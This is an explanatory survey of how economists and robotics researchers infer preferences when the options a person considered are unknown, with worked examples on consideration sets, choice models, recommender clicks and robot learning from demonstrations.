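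Designers can often choose which options to include by judging how hard each would have been for the person, rather than making the whole set large or small. They can't sort the options by reward, because the robot hasn't learned it yet. Someone who carried a cup at a tilt could almost certainly have dropped it, but may well have been unable to hold it level. The robot can therefore count the easier options as rejected and leave out the harder ones, which is roughly what Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm does.

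## Can choices alone reveal both the options considered and the preferences?

Without further assumptions, a person's choices can't reveal both their preferences and the options they considered, however many choices a designer observes. To judge which options were hard for someone, the designer therefore has to know something about that person besides what they chose.

### Any choice fits any preference

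Economists call the options a person actually evaluates the consideration set. If this set could be any subset of the available options, every record of choices would fit every preference, because the person might have noticed only what they chose each time. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay credit this point to Daniel Hausman in *Revealed Attention* (2012).

More data doesn't help, because the same explanation works for each new choice. Searching for the reward function and choice sets that together best predict the recorded choices doesn't help either. Sets containing only the chosen option always fit best, because they predict each choice with certainty under every reward function.

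Economists have known about this difficulty since at least 1960, when Block and Marschak observed that ordinary choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from that observation.

### Would it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and blind spots. Even a machine that knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly can only narrow the possibilities to pairs that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

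Someone who notices only one option in each situation has exactly this planner, since their reward function cannot affect what they choose. The argument about choice sets therefore reaches the same conclusion while allowing much less irrationality, because it assumes that people always pick the best option they notice and go wrong only in what they notice.

When many explanations fit, a natural response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only a little extra code to produce the policy, because it can run the planner on the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

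- a planner that ignores the reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else

Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ fit the behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then runs $p$, which takes hardly any extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that his hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence,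 that his hand is stronger.

A preference for simplicity is still useful. It counts against explanations with needless detail, such as that a shopper overlooks the dull pack for a different reason every day of the week. It can also help to choose among the explanations left after other assumptions have ruled out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some such assumptions.

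They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing out, for example, how much detail it would take to specify a single human bias exactly. If the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation may tie with the absurd ones, and simplicity still wouldn't single it out. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

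### When removing an option changes the choice

Economists make progress by restricting how attention can work. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that if a person doesn't notice an option, removing it leaves their attention unchanged. Let $S$ be the menu, meaning the options on offer, and let $\Gamma(S)$ be the ones the person considers. The assumption is

$$\Gamma(S \setminus x) = \Gamma(S) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S)$$

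They call a rule with this property an attention filter. It describes a shopper who is unaware of a product and so considers the same options after it sells out. It also describes someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, because losing a more expensive one doesn't change which three are cheapest.

Suppose a canteen serves some or all of pasta, soup and curry each day, and a customer always makes the same choice from a given menu. The table lists the customer's choices and two explanations that fit them.

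| Menu | Choice | Noticed, if the ranking is curry, pasta, soup | Noticed, if the ranking is pasta, soup, curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta, soup, curry | Pasta | Pasta, soup | All three |
| Pasta, soup | Pasta | Pasta, soup | Pasta, soup |
| Soup, curry | Soup | Soup | Soup, curry |
| Pasta, curry | Curry | Pasta, curry | Curry |

If the customer noticed everything, no ranking would fit their choices, because they pick pasta over soup, soup over curry, and curry over pasta. When soup is removed from the full menu, the customer switches from pasta to curry. If they hadn't noticed the soup, removing it would have left their attention unchanged, and they would have picked pasta again. So they did notice the soup, and since they chose pasta anyway, they prefer pasta to soup. Where curry ranks remains unknown.

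Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that everything the choices reveal about preferences follows from this kind of reasoning and the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The choices also reveal some inattention. If someone is known to prefer A to B but picks B from a menu containing A, they must have missed A.

The method can contradict the obvious reading of someone's choices. In another of their examples, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products, and likes T best, then X, then Z, then Y. The shop puts Y and Z in that aisle whenever it has them. X and Y are too bulky to share an aisle, and T goes in only if there is space left. With all four in stock, the shopper buys Z. When Y sells out, X takes its place and the shopper buys X. When Z sells out too, T takes its place and the shopper buys T. The first switch shows that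 the shopper prefers Z to Y, and the second shows that they prefer X to Z. They therefore prefer X to Y, even though they never buy X while Y is in stock.

The method requires one person's choices from several menus, including menus that differ by a single option. These choices refute the assumption if they imply that the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no attention filter can explain such a cycle.

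The method reveals nothing about people whose choices all fit a single ranking, because they may have considered every option or only the ones they chose. If the economist also assumes that people consider at least two options on every menu, choices from pairs reveal the whole ranking, but this result depends mostly on the extra assumption.

The attention filter is doubtful for crowded shelves, where having fewer products may make each one easier to notice. Suppose a shelf holds brands X, Y and Z, and a shopper notices only X and buys it. After Y sells out, the shopper notices Z on the emptier shelf and buys that instead. The method would conclude that they prefer X to Y, though they never noticed Y.

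### When each option has its own chance of being noticed

Real shoppers often make different choices from the same menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, attribute this variation entirely to attention. In their model, a person notices option $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)$, independently of whether they notice anything else, and then picks the best option they noticed. If they notice nothing, they choose nothing, for example by leaving the shop. The probability of choosing $a$ from menu $A$ is

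$$p(a, A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A:\, b \succ a} \big(1 - \gamma(b)\big)$$

Here $b \succ a$ means that the person prefers $b$ to $a$. To choose $a$, they have to notice it and miss everything better.

Suppose a shopper prefers the dull pack of peanuts but notices it on only 20 per cent of trips, and the flashy pack on 90 per cent.

| Packs on the shelf | Buys dull | Buys flashy | Buys nothing |
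|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Dull only | 20% | – | 80% |
| Flashy only | – | 90% | 10% |

The changes in purchases between menus show that the shopper prefers the dull pack, even though the flashy pack outsells it by more than three to one. Removing the dull pack raises purchases of the flashy pack from 72 to 90 per cent, because the shopper sometimes passed over the flashy pack for the dull one. Removing the flashy pack leaves purchases of the dull pack at 20 per cent. In this model, an option's sales rise when a better option is removed and stay the same when a worse one is removed.

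The rows with a single pack give the attention probabilities directly. If the shop always stocks at least two packs, Manzini and Mariotti can recover the probabilities from how often the person buys nothing, provided there are at least three packs in all:

$$\gamma(a) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{p(\text{nothing}, \{a,b\}) \; p(\text{nothing}, \{a,c\})}{p(\text{nothing}, \{b,c\})}}$$

For example, the shop might add a third pack that the shopper notices half the time. The shopper buys nothing on 8 per cent of trips when the shelf has the dull and flashy packs, 40 per cent when it has the dull and third packs, and 5 per cent when it has the flashy and third packs. The formula correctly gives $1 - \sqrt{0.08 \times 0.40 / 0.05} = 0.2$ as the chance that the shopper notices the dull pack.

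This requires many choices from each of several menus and a record of the occasions when the person chose nothing, which a shop's receipts don't include. The model also assumes that the chance of noticing an option is the same on every menu. Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge that this assumption is substantive, though they cite a study of product brands that supports treating attention to each brand as independent. They can't drop the assumption because, as they prove, the model would fit any data if attention could vary freely with the menu.

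Another objection is that preferences may vary too. If a Boltzmann-rational shopper considers everything, removing either pack makes them more likely to buy the other. Enough data would therefore show that such a shopper doesn't fit Manzini and Mariotti's model. But if a shopper's attention and taste both vary, the model cannot separate the two.

At the opposite extreme, the model in *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) allows any probability distribution over consideration sets, but assumes customers pick each item in their set with equal probability, as if they liked everything in it equally. In this model too, choices from all possible menus determine a single distribution over consideration sets. On grocery sales, the model predicted about as well as models that include preference rankings.

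The two models can't both be right about the peanuts. Akchen and Mitrofanov's model requires that adding the dull pack reduces the flashy pack's sales by exactly as much as adding the flashy pack reduces the dull pack's, but in the table the reductions are 18 percentage points and zero. In general, though, when economists prove that only one answer fits the data, they mean only one within the model they have assumed.

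### When only the size of the set is known

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) assume much less about attention and accept a less exact answer. They assume only that everyone considers at least $\kappa$ (kappa) options, where $\kappa$ is a known number of 2 or more. People can form the sets of options they consider in any way, including ways that depend on their preferences. For example, people who dislike risk may never look at the riskier options.

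If someone picks the best of at least $\kappa$ options, at least $\kappa - 1$ options must be worse than their choice. So the choice must be among their $n - \kappa + 1$ best of the $n$ feasible options. With three options and $\kappa = 2$, people never choose the one they like least.

Barseghyan and colleagues apply this to car insurance, where customers choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. A policy with a lower deductible costs more per year. Suppose that 30 per cent of customers choose a $250 deductible, 50 per cent choose $500 and 20 per cent choose $1,000, and that nobody ranks $500 last. The table gives the share of customers who might like $250 best.

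| Options that everyone considers | Share who like $250 best |
|---|---|
| All three | 30% |
| At least two | 0% to 80% |
| At least one | 0% to 100% |

In the middle row, the share of people who like $250 best could be zero, because everyone who chose $250 might have liked $500 better and not considered it. The share could also be as high as 80 per cent, because everyone who chose $500 might have liked $250 better and not considered it. Those who chose $1,000 can't have liked $250 best, because $1,000 would then be their worst option.

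Econometricians call this approach partial identification. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes its aim as finding every answer that fits both the data and the assumptions, then reporting how each further assumption narrows the range. Barseghyan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming a mathematical form for preferences and using differences between customers, such as the prices they face. The same distribution of preferences must then explain the choices at every price.

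Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single answer. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) does this by assuming, among other things, that the options a customer considers don't depend on how much the customer dislikes risk. The method also needs data on people who buy two kinds of car insurance whose prices vary separately.

The approach of Barseghyan and colleagues can work with one choice per person and an unchanging menu. Its weakness is that $\kappa$ usually has to come from outside the choice data. The shopper who saw only one pack of peanuts violates $\kappa = 2$. The approach can allow for such people, but only by assuming a known limit on how common they are. A small $\kappa$ also rules out few possible preferences when there are many options. With 100 products and $\kappa = 2$, a purchase shows only that the product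 wasn't the buyer's least favourite of the 100.

### When prices affect attention

*What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) finds evidence of inattention in how demand responds to changes in a product's characteristics, such as its price. Earlier methods relied on surveys of what people had considered or on assumptions about which characteristics affect attention and which affect preferences.

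The argument starts from a symmetry that holds when everyone considers every option. Suppose all the customers of an energy company compare its two plans, A and B. If B's price rises by £1, the customers who only just preferred B move to A. If A's price rises by £1 instead, the customers who only just preferred A move to B. For small price changes, A gains as many customers in the first case as B gains in the second, because both groups were almost indifferent between the plans.

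The symmetry breaks down if a price change also affects what people consider. Suppose customers stay on plan A if they do nothing. Out of 1,000 customers, 600 stay on A without looking at plan B. The other 400 compare the plans, and 100 of them choose B. If B's price rises by £1, 8 customers move to A. If A's price rises by £1 instead, 8 customers move to B in response to the price difference, but the higher bill also prompts 20 more people to compare the plans, and a quarter of them, 5 people, choose B. So B gains 13 customers, compared with the 8 that A gained.

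The extra 5 customers measure the change in attention. They are 5 per cent of B's original 100 customers, and the number of people comparing plans also rose by 5 per cent, from 400 to 420. To see why the two percentages match, let $\mu(p_A)$ be the share of customers who compare the plans when A costs $p_A$, and let $q$ be the share of those who then choose B, which depends only on the difference in price. B's share of all customers is $s_B = \mu q$, and A's share is $s_A = 1 - s_B$. The difference between the two responses is

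$$\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial p_A} - \frac{\partial s_A}{\partial p_B} = \mu'(p_A) \, q = \frac{\mu'(p_A)}{\mu(p_A)} \, s_B$$

Dividing by $s_B$ gives the proportional rate at which attention grows with A's price. An economist who also knows a price at which everyone compares the plans can work back from that price to the share who compare them today. In the example, that share is 40 per cent. Since 10 per cent of all customers have B, a quarter of those who compare the plans prefer it. Someone who assumed that everyone had compared the plans would conclude that only a tenth prefer B.

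This method doesn't require any option to disappear, but it needs enough data to measure how demand for each product responds to the other's price. Those prices have to change for reasons unrelated to shifts in what customers want. The interpretation depends on the assumed link between price and attention. If a rise in B's price prompted just as many people to compare the plans, the asymmetry would be twice as large for the same effect on attention. Asymmetry can also arise without inattention, for example if customers take a high price for one plan as a sign of quality.

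If attention doesn't respond to prices at all, the symmetry holds and the method detects nothing. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 customers never look at the plans, whatever the prices. The two price rises then have equal effects, just as they would if all 1,000 had compared the plans and 900 of them preferred A.

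## How do economists estimate preferences when the options considered are hidden?

If 600 of the energy company's 1,000 customers never look at the plans, whatever the prices, an economist needs another source of information about attention. Economists have mostly used one of three approaches: averaging over the sets a person might have considered, comparing the choice only with options the person must have known about, or looking for something that changes what people notice without changing what they like.

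### Averaging over the possible sets

Charles Manski proposed in 1977 that when the choice set is unknown, the probability of a choice should be an average over every set that could have produced it:

$$P(c \mid r) = \sum_{C \ni c} P(C) \, P(c \mid r, C)$$

Here $P(C)$ is the probability that the person considered exactly the set $C$, and $P(c \mid r, C)$ is given by the Boltzmann formula for that set. Crawford and colleagues describe this as the most popular approach.

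Suppose the robot in the peanut example assumes a 0.5 probability that the shopper noticed the dull pack, with $\beta = 2$ as before. A shopper who likes flash then buys the flashy pack with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.94$, and one who likes value buys it with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.56$. After one purchase of the flashy pack, the probability that the shopper likes flash is $0.94/(0.94 + 0.56)$, or 0.63. This is between 0.50, the correct value if the shopper saw only the flashy pack, and 0.88, the correct value if they saw both.

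With several purchases, the robot also needs an assumption about how noticing the dull pack on one trip relates to noticing it on the next. If the shopper has a fresh one-half chance of noticing it each time, the robot averages the probability of the purchase over noticing and not noticing within each trip, then multiplies the results across trips. If the shopper either always notices it or never does, the robot multiplies the probabilities across trips for each kind of shopper, then averages over the two kinds. The table gives the resulting probability of "likes flash".

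| Flashy packs bought in a row | Sees both packs every time | Fresh chance on each trip | Always or never notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Over 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.52 |

In the last column, more purchases eventually make the robot less sure of the shopper's taste. A shopper who likes flash and sees both packs would still buy the dull one on 12 per cent of trips, so a long run of only flashy purchases suggests that the shopper never sees the dull pack. If so, the robot can't learn the shopper's taste from these purchases.

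That column is not always the safe choice, though. A shopper who likes value and has a fresh one-half chance of noticing the dull pack on each trip might buy the flashy pack six times in ten trips and the dull one four times. The fresh-chance model makes the robot 99 per cent confident, correctly, that the shopper likes value. The always-or-never model makes it 98 per cent confident that they like flash. Under that model, a single dull purchase means the shopper sees both packs every time, and a shopper who sees both and buys the flashy one more often presumably prefers it. Averaging over possible choice sets can therefore still give a confident wrong answer if the average is taken over the whole series of trips when the set actually varies from trip to trip.

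The other difficulty is the number of sets. Each additional product could be in the set or out of it, so the number doubles every time. With 10 products, 512 different sets contain the one the person bought, and with 30 products more than 500 million do. A common shortcut is to assume that people notice each product independently, as in Manzini and Mariotti's model. If $\phi_j$ is the chance of noticing product $j$, then

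$$P(C) = \prod_{j \in C} \phi_j \prod_{k \notin C} (1 - \phi_k)$$

and the economist has to estimate one number per product instead of one per set. Crawford and colleagues point out a cost. The usual formulas for $\phi_j$ never reach exactly 0 or 1, so every conceivable set gets some probability, including sets that no customer could have faced. If two products never share a shelf, for example, the estimate still gives weight to comparisons between them, and this can bias the estimated preferences.

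### Comparing only options the person certainly had

Using a 1978 result by Daniel McFadden, economists can estimate preferences without a model of attention if they can list some of the options the person considered. McFadden was studying where people choose to live. He assumed that the choice set was known but too large to compute with, and asked whether a sample of it would be enough.

Let $C$ be the true set and $D$ a shorter list that the economist draws from it after seeing the choice, always keeping the chosen option. Let $q(D \mid c)$ be the probability of drawing $D$ when the person chose $c$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person chose $c$, given that the economist drew $D$, is

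$$P(c \mid r, D) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C) \, q(D \mid c)}{\sum_{c' \in D} P(c' \mid r, C) \, q(D \mid c')} = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c)) \, q(D \mid c)}{\sum_{c' \in D} \exp(\beta \, r(c')) \, q(D \mid c')}$$

The second step works because every $P(c' \mid r, C)$ has the same denominator, the sum over all of $C$, which cancels. The economist doesn't need to compute that sum or know what else was in $C$.

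If $q(D \mid c')$ is the same for every option in $D$, it cancels as well and leaves the ordinary Boltzmann formula applied to the short list. McFadden called this the uniform conditioning property. It holds if the economist keeps the house a buyer chose and adds nine others at random from the rest of the buyer's set. It fails if the economist keeps the chosen house and adds the next more expensive one. The buyer then takes the cheaper house in every pair, and the uncorrected formula implies an extreme desire to save money. Keeping the terms $q(D \mid c')$ doesn't help, because the economist would have drawn a different pair if the buyer had chosen the more expensive house. So $q$ is zero for that house, and the choice gives no information about the buyer's preferences. The correction works only if every option in $D$ could have led to the same list. If the economist instead adds the next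 more expensive house with probability 2/3 and the next cheaper one otherwise, either house in a pair could have been the buyer's choice, and keeping the terms removes the bias.

None of this justifies adding options the person did not have. If $a$ is outside the true set, $P(a \mid r, C)$ is zero, but the last expression would give it a positive term, $\exp(\beta \, r(a))$. The cancellation also relies on the Boltzmann model's assumption that the relative odds of two options do not depend on the other options available, although *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) cites extensions to more flexible models.

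### Lists built from past purchases

An economist who can't see the choice set can't sample from it at random, but a person's other purchases reveal part of it. Someone who bought a chocolate bar in March knew about it then. Crawford and colleagues call a list of products built from such purchases a sufficient set. What belongs on the list depends on how awareness changes over time. If the person considers the same products throughout, the list can include everything they ever bought. If they discover products but don't forget them, the list for each purchase can include only what they had bought by then. If neighbours all have the same shops available, one person's list can include what the others bought.

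The original version of this method violated McFadden's condition. Suppose someone buys bar A one week and bar B the next. The list is {A, B}, so the method compared their purchases with all four possible sequences, AA, AB, BA and BB. But buying A twice would have produced a list containing only A, and buying B twice a list containing only B, so AA and BB don't belong in the comparison.

Crawford and colleagues' correction compares the observed sequence of purchases only with sequences that would have led to the same set of comparisons. For the two chocolate bars, that leaves AB and BA. The person's lasting fondness for each bar counts equally in both sequences and cancels out, so these two purchases can show whether price matters but not which bar the person likes better. For example, if A was discounted in the first week and B in the second, a person who bought A and then B bought each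 bar when it was cheap.

Repeat purchases are more informative about preferences. When people discover products over time, the corrected method uses only purchases of a product the person had bought before, and compares that product with everything else they had bought by then. From the sequence A, B, B, C, it uses only the second purchase of B, as evidence that the person preferred B to A on that day.

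Guevara keeps the simple list and asks when the correction term would cancel. A product that someone often chooses is more likely to appear in their purchase history, which distorts the comparison. For a person with a fixed choice set, he shows that the correction for product $i$ is proportional to $n_i / P(i)$, where $n_i is the number of times they bought it and $P(i)$ is the probability that they choose it. Over a long history, the share of purchases that went to $i$ approaches $P(i)$, so the ratio becomes about the same for every product and cancels. This requires that the person's tastes, their choice set and the products' characteristics all stay the same. A longer history improves the approximation but makes these assumptions less believable. Guevara thinks they could hold for recent supermarket purchases but is more doubtful about journeys, because travel times change from day to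 day.

The flaw seems to matter little in practice. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 consumers who each made ten choices from up to five products. When half of them lacked one product at random and the economist assumed everyone had all five, the estimated weight on the products' one characteristic was off by 36 per cent. When the economist instead used lists built from past purchases, even under the original rules, the error was about 1 per cent. However, the simulated consumers chose by the Boltzmann formula, and each one's choice set stayed the same.

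The lists also changed the results for real purchases of chocolate eaten outside the home. Crawford and colleagues estimated an average weight on price of −1.74 with every product in the choice set, −0.78 with only past purchases, and −0.60 with only purchases from the previous 12 months. With full choice sets, a one-standard-deviation increase in advertising raised a bar's estimated value to the consumer by 52.5 pence, almost as much as the average price of 58 pence, but with the 12-month lists the increase was only 25.9 pence. One plausible reason for the drop is that some people learn from advertising that a bar exists, and a model that assumes everyone already knows about every bar must attribute the extra sales to stronger preferences.

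The method reveals little about what a person dislikes, because options they always reject never get onto the list. A purchase history looks the same whether someone saw a product every day for years and refused it or never saw it at all. The method also can't predict what people would buy if a shop drew their attention to more products, because it doesn't estimate what they notice.

### Advertising that changes what people notice

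An economist can estimate attention and preferences together by using something that affects only attention. Suppose that every shopper notices the flashy pack of peanuts, and 10 per cent buy the dull one. The maker of the dull pack then runs a campaign that reaches every shopper, and the dull pack's share rises to 60 per cent. If the campaign made shoppers notice the pack without changing their preferences, then 60 per cent of shoppers prefer the dull pack, and one in six of those noticed it before the campaign.

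*Limited Information and Advertising in the U.S. Personal Computer Industry* (Goeree, 2008) applied this idea to computers sold to American households between 1996 and 1998. The leading 15 firms introduced about 200 new products a year, so few buyers can have known about them all. In Goeree's model, a person's chance of knowing about a computer depends on how much its maker advertises it in each medium, how much the person uses those media, and how long the computer has been on sale. The data on media use came from a household survey, which also recorded the manufacturer of any computer the household had recently bought.

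An average of 176 models were on sale each quarter, so about $5 \times 10^{52}$ different choice sets contain any given model. Goeree used simulation to avoid summing over all of them. For each simulated consumer, she drew one choice set at random according to the awareness probabilities and calculated purchase probabilities for that set alone.

She estimated a median markup of 19 per cent, where the markup is the share of the price left after production costs. Models that assumed full information put it at only 5 per cent. Nobody observed the production costs. The markups follow from the estimated demand, on the assumption that firms set the most profitable prices. For a firm with one product, the rule is

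$$\frac{\text{price} - \text{cost}}{\text{price}} = \frac{1}{\text{percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1 per cent}}$$

By this rule, a markup of 19 per cent means that a 1 per cent price rise loses about 5 per cent of sales, and a markup of 5 per cent means that it loses 20 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the firms in the study sold many models each. They do illustrate how, on Goeree's account, the full-information model overstates buyers' sensitivity to price. If buyers know of 176 computers, almost every computer has a close rival and a small price rise drives its buyers away, but a buyer who knows of only five has fewer alternatives.

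The estimates depend on the assumption that advertising informs people without persuading them. In the peanut example, if the campaign also made people like the dull pack more, 60 per cent would overstate how many preferred it beforehand. Goeree also assumes that people learn nothing about other computers from an advertisement for one. She acknowledges that allowing for such spillovers would greatly complicate the model.

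### How much do the answers change?

Goeree assumes a particular formula for choice within the set, as do Crawford and colleagues. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, do without one for most of their analysis. They need each person to choose at least three times from a set that doesn't change, and with only three choices, they also need each market to have few different sets. The pattern of repeat purchases then separates attention from preference. If many households buy a brand but each buys it rarely, people often consider it and usually prefer something else, whereas people seldom consider a brand that only a few households buy but those few choose nearly every time.

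One study examined three consecutive purchases of breakfast cereal by each of 47,509 American households in 34 markets, and grouped the cereals into five brands: General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, store brands and everything else. It estimated that about 70 per cent of households considered four or five brands and about 16 per cent considered only one.

The ranking of brands changed too. In the five largest markets, General Mills was the most popular brand in four if every household considered everything. When Aguiar and Kashaev estimated the choice sets and looked only at households that considered all five brands, it led in one. Two of the changes are tiny. In one market Kellogg leads General Mills by 34.6 to 33.4 per cent, and in another by 32.0 to 31.9. A third market shows a much larger change, with Kellogg falling from 29 to 10 per cent and the "everything else" group rising from 17 to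 50. (In the fifth market, no households considered all five brands, according to the estimates.)

These comparisons involve different people as well as different assumptions. In the largest market, "everything else" made up 13 per cent of purchases among households that considered all five brands, but 65 per cent among those that considered every brand except Quaker. Quaker's share in the first group was only 9 per cent, so its absence can't explain the difference. The two groups must have different tastes, so a ranking for one group isn't a corrected ranking for the whole market.

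The estimated responses to price changed more than most of the rankings did. In the same market, a 1 per cent rise in Kellogg's price was estimated to cut its sales by 2.0 per cent assuming everyone considered every option, and by 1.1 per cent assuming choice sets varied. For Quaker, the figures were 2.4 and 0.7 per cent. The estimate for the "everything else" group hardly changed.

There are two reasons to be careful with these estimates. First, the markets average about 1,400 households, fewer than the 2,000 in Aguiar and Kashaev's simulations. Even with 2,000, they recovered all five choice sets in 64 per cent of runs under one design and 29 per cent under another, although on average they found more than four of the five. Second, the method can't distinguish a household that compares all five brands every week and always prefers Kellogg from one that considers only Kellogg, because the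 model assumes that people sometimes choose each option they consider.

In insurance, hidden choice sets affect conclusions about how much people dislike risk. Some earlier studies of insurance choices estimated levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. Barseghyan and colleagues, who assume only a minimum size for each choice set, find that low risk aversion can explain the deductibles people choose for car insurance, with at least a quarter of households almost indifferent to risk. This explanation requires that more than three in four households considered only some of the available deductibles. Ordinary preferences and limited attention could therefore together produce the data, but other explanations remain possible.

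In the studies of computers, chocolate and cereal, assuming full choice sets mostly made people look more sensitive to price. Shrinking the estimates would not always correct the error, because the same assumption can also pull them towards zero. In simulations by Crawford and colleagues, it reduced the estimated weight from a true value of 2 to about 1.3 when half the consumers lacked one product. The direction probably depends on which options people miss. If they miss options at random, their choices look like random mistakes, and the estimated weights shrink. If they mostly miss expensive products, they seem to be avoiding high prices. The peanut shopper missed the cheap pack and so seemed to like high prices.

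### Items that nobody clicked

A recommender system that picks films or products for a website's front page faces this problem on a much larger scale. It must learn a user's tastes from clicks on a small fraction of a huge catalogue. The user may have seen and disliked an unclicked item, or never scrolled down to it. If the system treats every unclicked item as rejected, it adds nearly the whole catalogue to the user's choice set.

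*Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano, 2023) reports that customers of online platforms usually consider only a small subset of the listings. In the paper's tests on such platforms, models in which people first form a consideration set and then choose from it significantly outperformed standard choice models. Better predictions help a platform forecast sales, but they don't prove that the model has correctly separated attention from preference.

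Other models estimate whether the user saw each item separately. Dawen Liang and colleagues proposed one in 2016. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a user saw an item, and $p$ the chance that they would click it if they saw it. If they didn't click, the probability that they saw it is

$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\mu (1 - p)}{1 - \mu p}$$

Suppose $\mu = 0.3$ and the user did not click on an item. If the item suits them badly and $p = 0.05$, there is a 29 per cent chance that they saw it. If it suits them well and $p = 0.8$, the chance is only 8 per cent, because they would probably have clicked on it. The system therefore treats a missing click as weaker evidence when it predicts that the user would like the item. This is Manski's averaging applied to one item at a time. However, if the system has wrongly inferred that a user loves westerns, it will explain each ignored western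 by assuming the user did not see it, and will be slow to correct the error.

A platform has an advantage over most economists because it has a record of what it put on the screen and where. Suppose that 90 per cent of users look at the top position in a list and 30 per cent look at the fifth. An item shown 1,000 times at the top gets 90 clicks, and another shown 1,000 times in fifth place gets 45. Among the users who looked, 10 per cent clicked the first item and 15 per cent clicked the second, so the second is more appealing even though it got fewer clicks. In 2017, Thorsten Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel developed a method that makes this correction by weighting each click by the inverse of the probability that the user looked at that position.

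The platform can estimate how many users look at each position by swapping items at random and comparing their clicks. Position then serves the same purpose as advertising did for Goeree, except that the platform can randomise it. The platform still has to assume that position affects only what people notice. If users trust an item more because it is at the top, some of the extra clicks reflect that trust, and the correction will be too large. Weighting can't help with an item the system has never shown, since there are no clicks on it to weight.

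## How can a robot work out what a person was able to do?

A robot arm has no record of the movements its user could have made, unlike a website, which has a record of the items it displayed. The robot has the demonstrations, the controls, and any information its designers have given it about the task.

### Waiting for the person to show everything

A person can do anything they have demonstrated, so the robot could take $C_R$ to be all the demonstrations so far and expect the set to fill up as it sees more.

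Jonnavittula and Losey show that this can take far too long. People who are teaching a robot try to show it good behaviour, so it rarely sees the worse options it needs for comparison. Proposition 4 in their paper considers a Boltzmann-rational person with $n$ options, whose rewards run from 0 to 1. The probability that a particular option with reward 0 appears at least once in $N$ demonstrations is at most

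$$1 - \left(\frac{n - 2 + e^{\beta}}{n - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}$$

The worst option is most likely to appear when one option has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is then $e^{\beta} + n - 1$, so each demonstration shows the worst option with probability $1/(e^{\beta} + n - 1)$.

Suppose someone carrying coffee with a robot arm can either tilt the cup or turn it upside down, and $\beta = 5$. They turn it upside down in about one demonstration in 149, so the robot has only a 29 per cent chance of seeing this at least once in 50 demonstrations. With five demonstrations, the most anyone gave per task in Jonnavittula and Losey's user study, the chance is 3 per cent. A more careless teacher, with $\beta = 2$, would almost certainly turn the cup upside down at least once in 50 demonstrations, which would show the robot that they could.

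### Adding similar and simpler alternatives

Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm generates the missing options itself, on the assumption that someone who managed a careful movement could also have made a clumsier or lazier one.

1. Collect the person's demonstrations and put them in $C_R$.
2. For each demonstration, generate alternatives that would have taken less care or effort, and add them to $C_R$.
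3. Infer the reward by Bayes' rule, with this $C_R$ in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula.

Some of the alternatives are noisier. The program bends the demonstrated path at random, as if the person's hand had slipped. Others need fewer inputs. To find these, the program looks for a sequence of joystick inputs $U$ that stays close to the demonstrated path $\xi$ with less pushing:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

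Here $g(U)$ is the path the inputs produce, and $\lVert U \rVert_1$ is the total amount of input. For alternatives with steadier inputs, the program replaces the last term with $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared changes between consecutive inputs.

The designer has to choose $\lambda$. Suppose a single push of size $u$ moves the cup $u$ centimetres, and the person moved it 10. The alternative minimises $(10 - u)^2 + \lambda u^2$, which gives $u = 10/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the alternative moves the cup 9.1 centimetres, so close to the demonstration that the robot learns little from comparing the two. With $\lambda = 9$, it moves the cup 1 centimetre, and the robot learns mainly that the person wanted the cup to move. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the right settings may depend on the environment.

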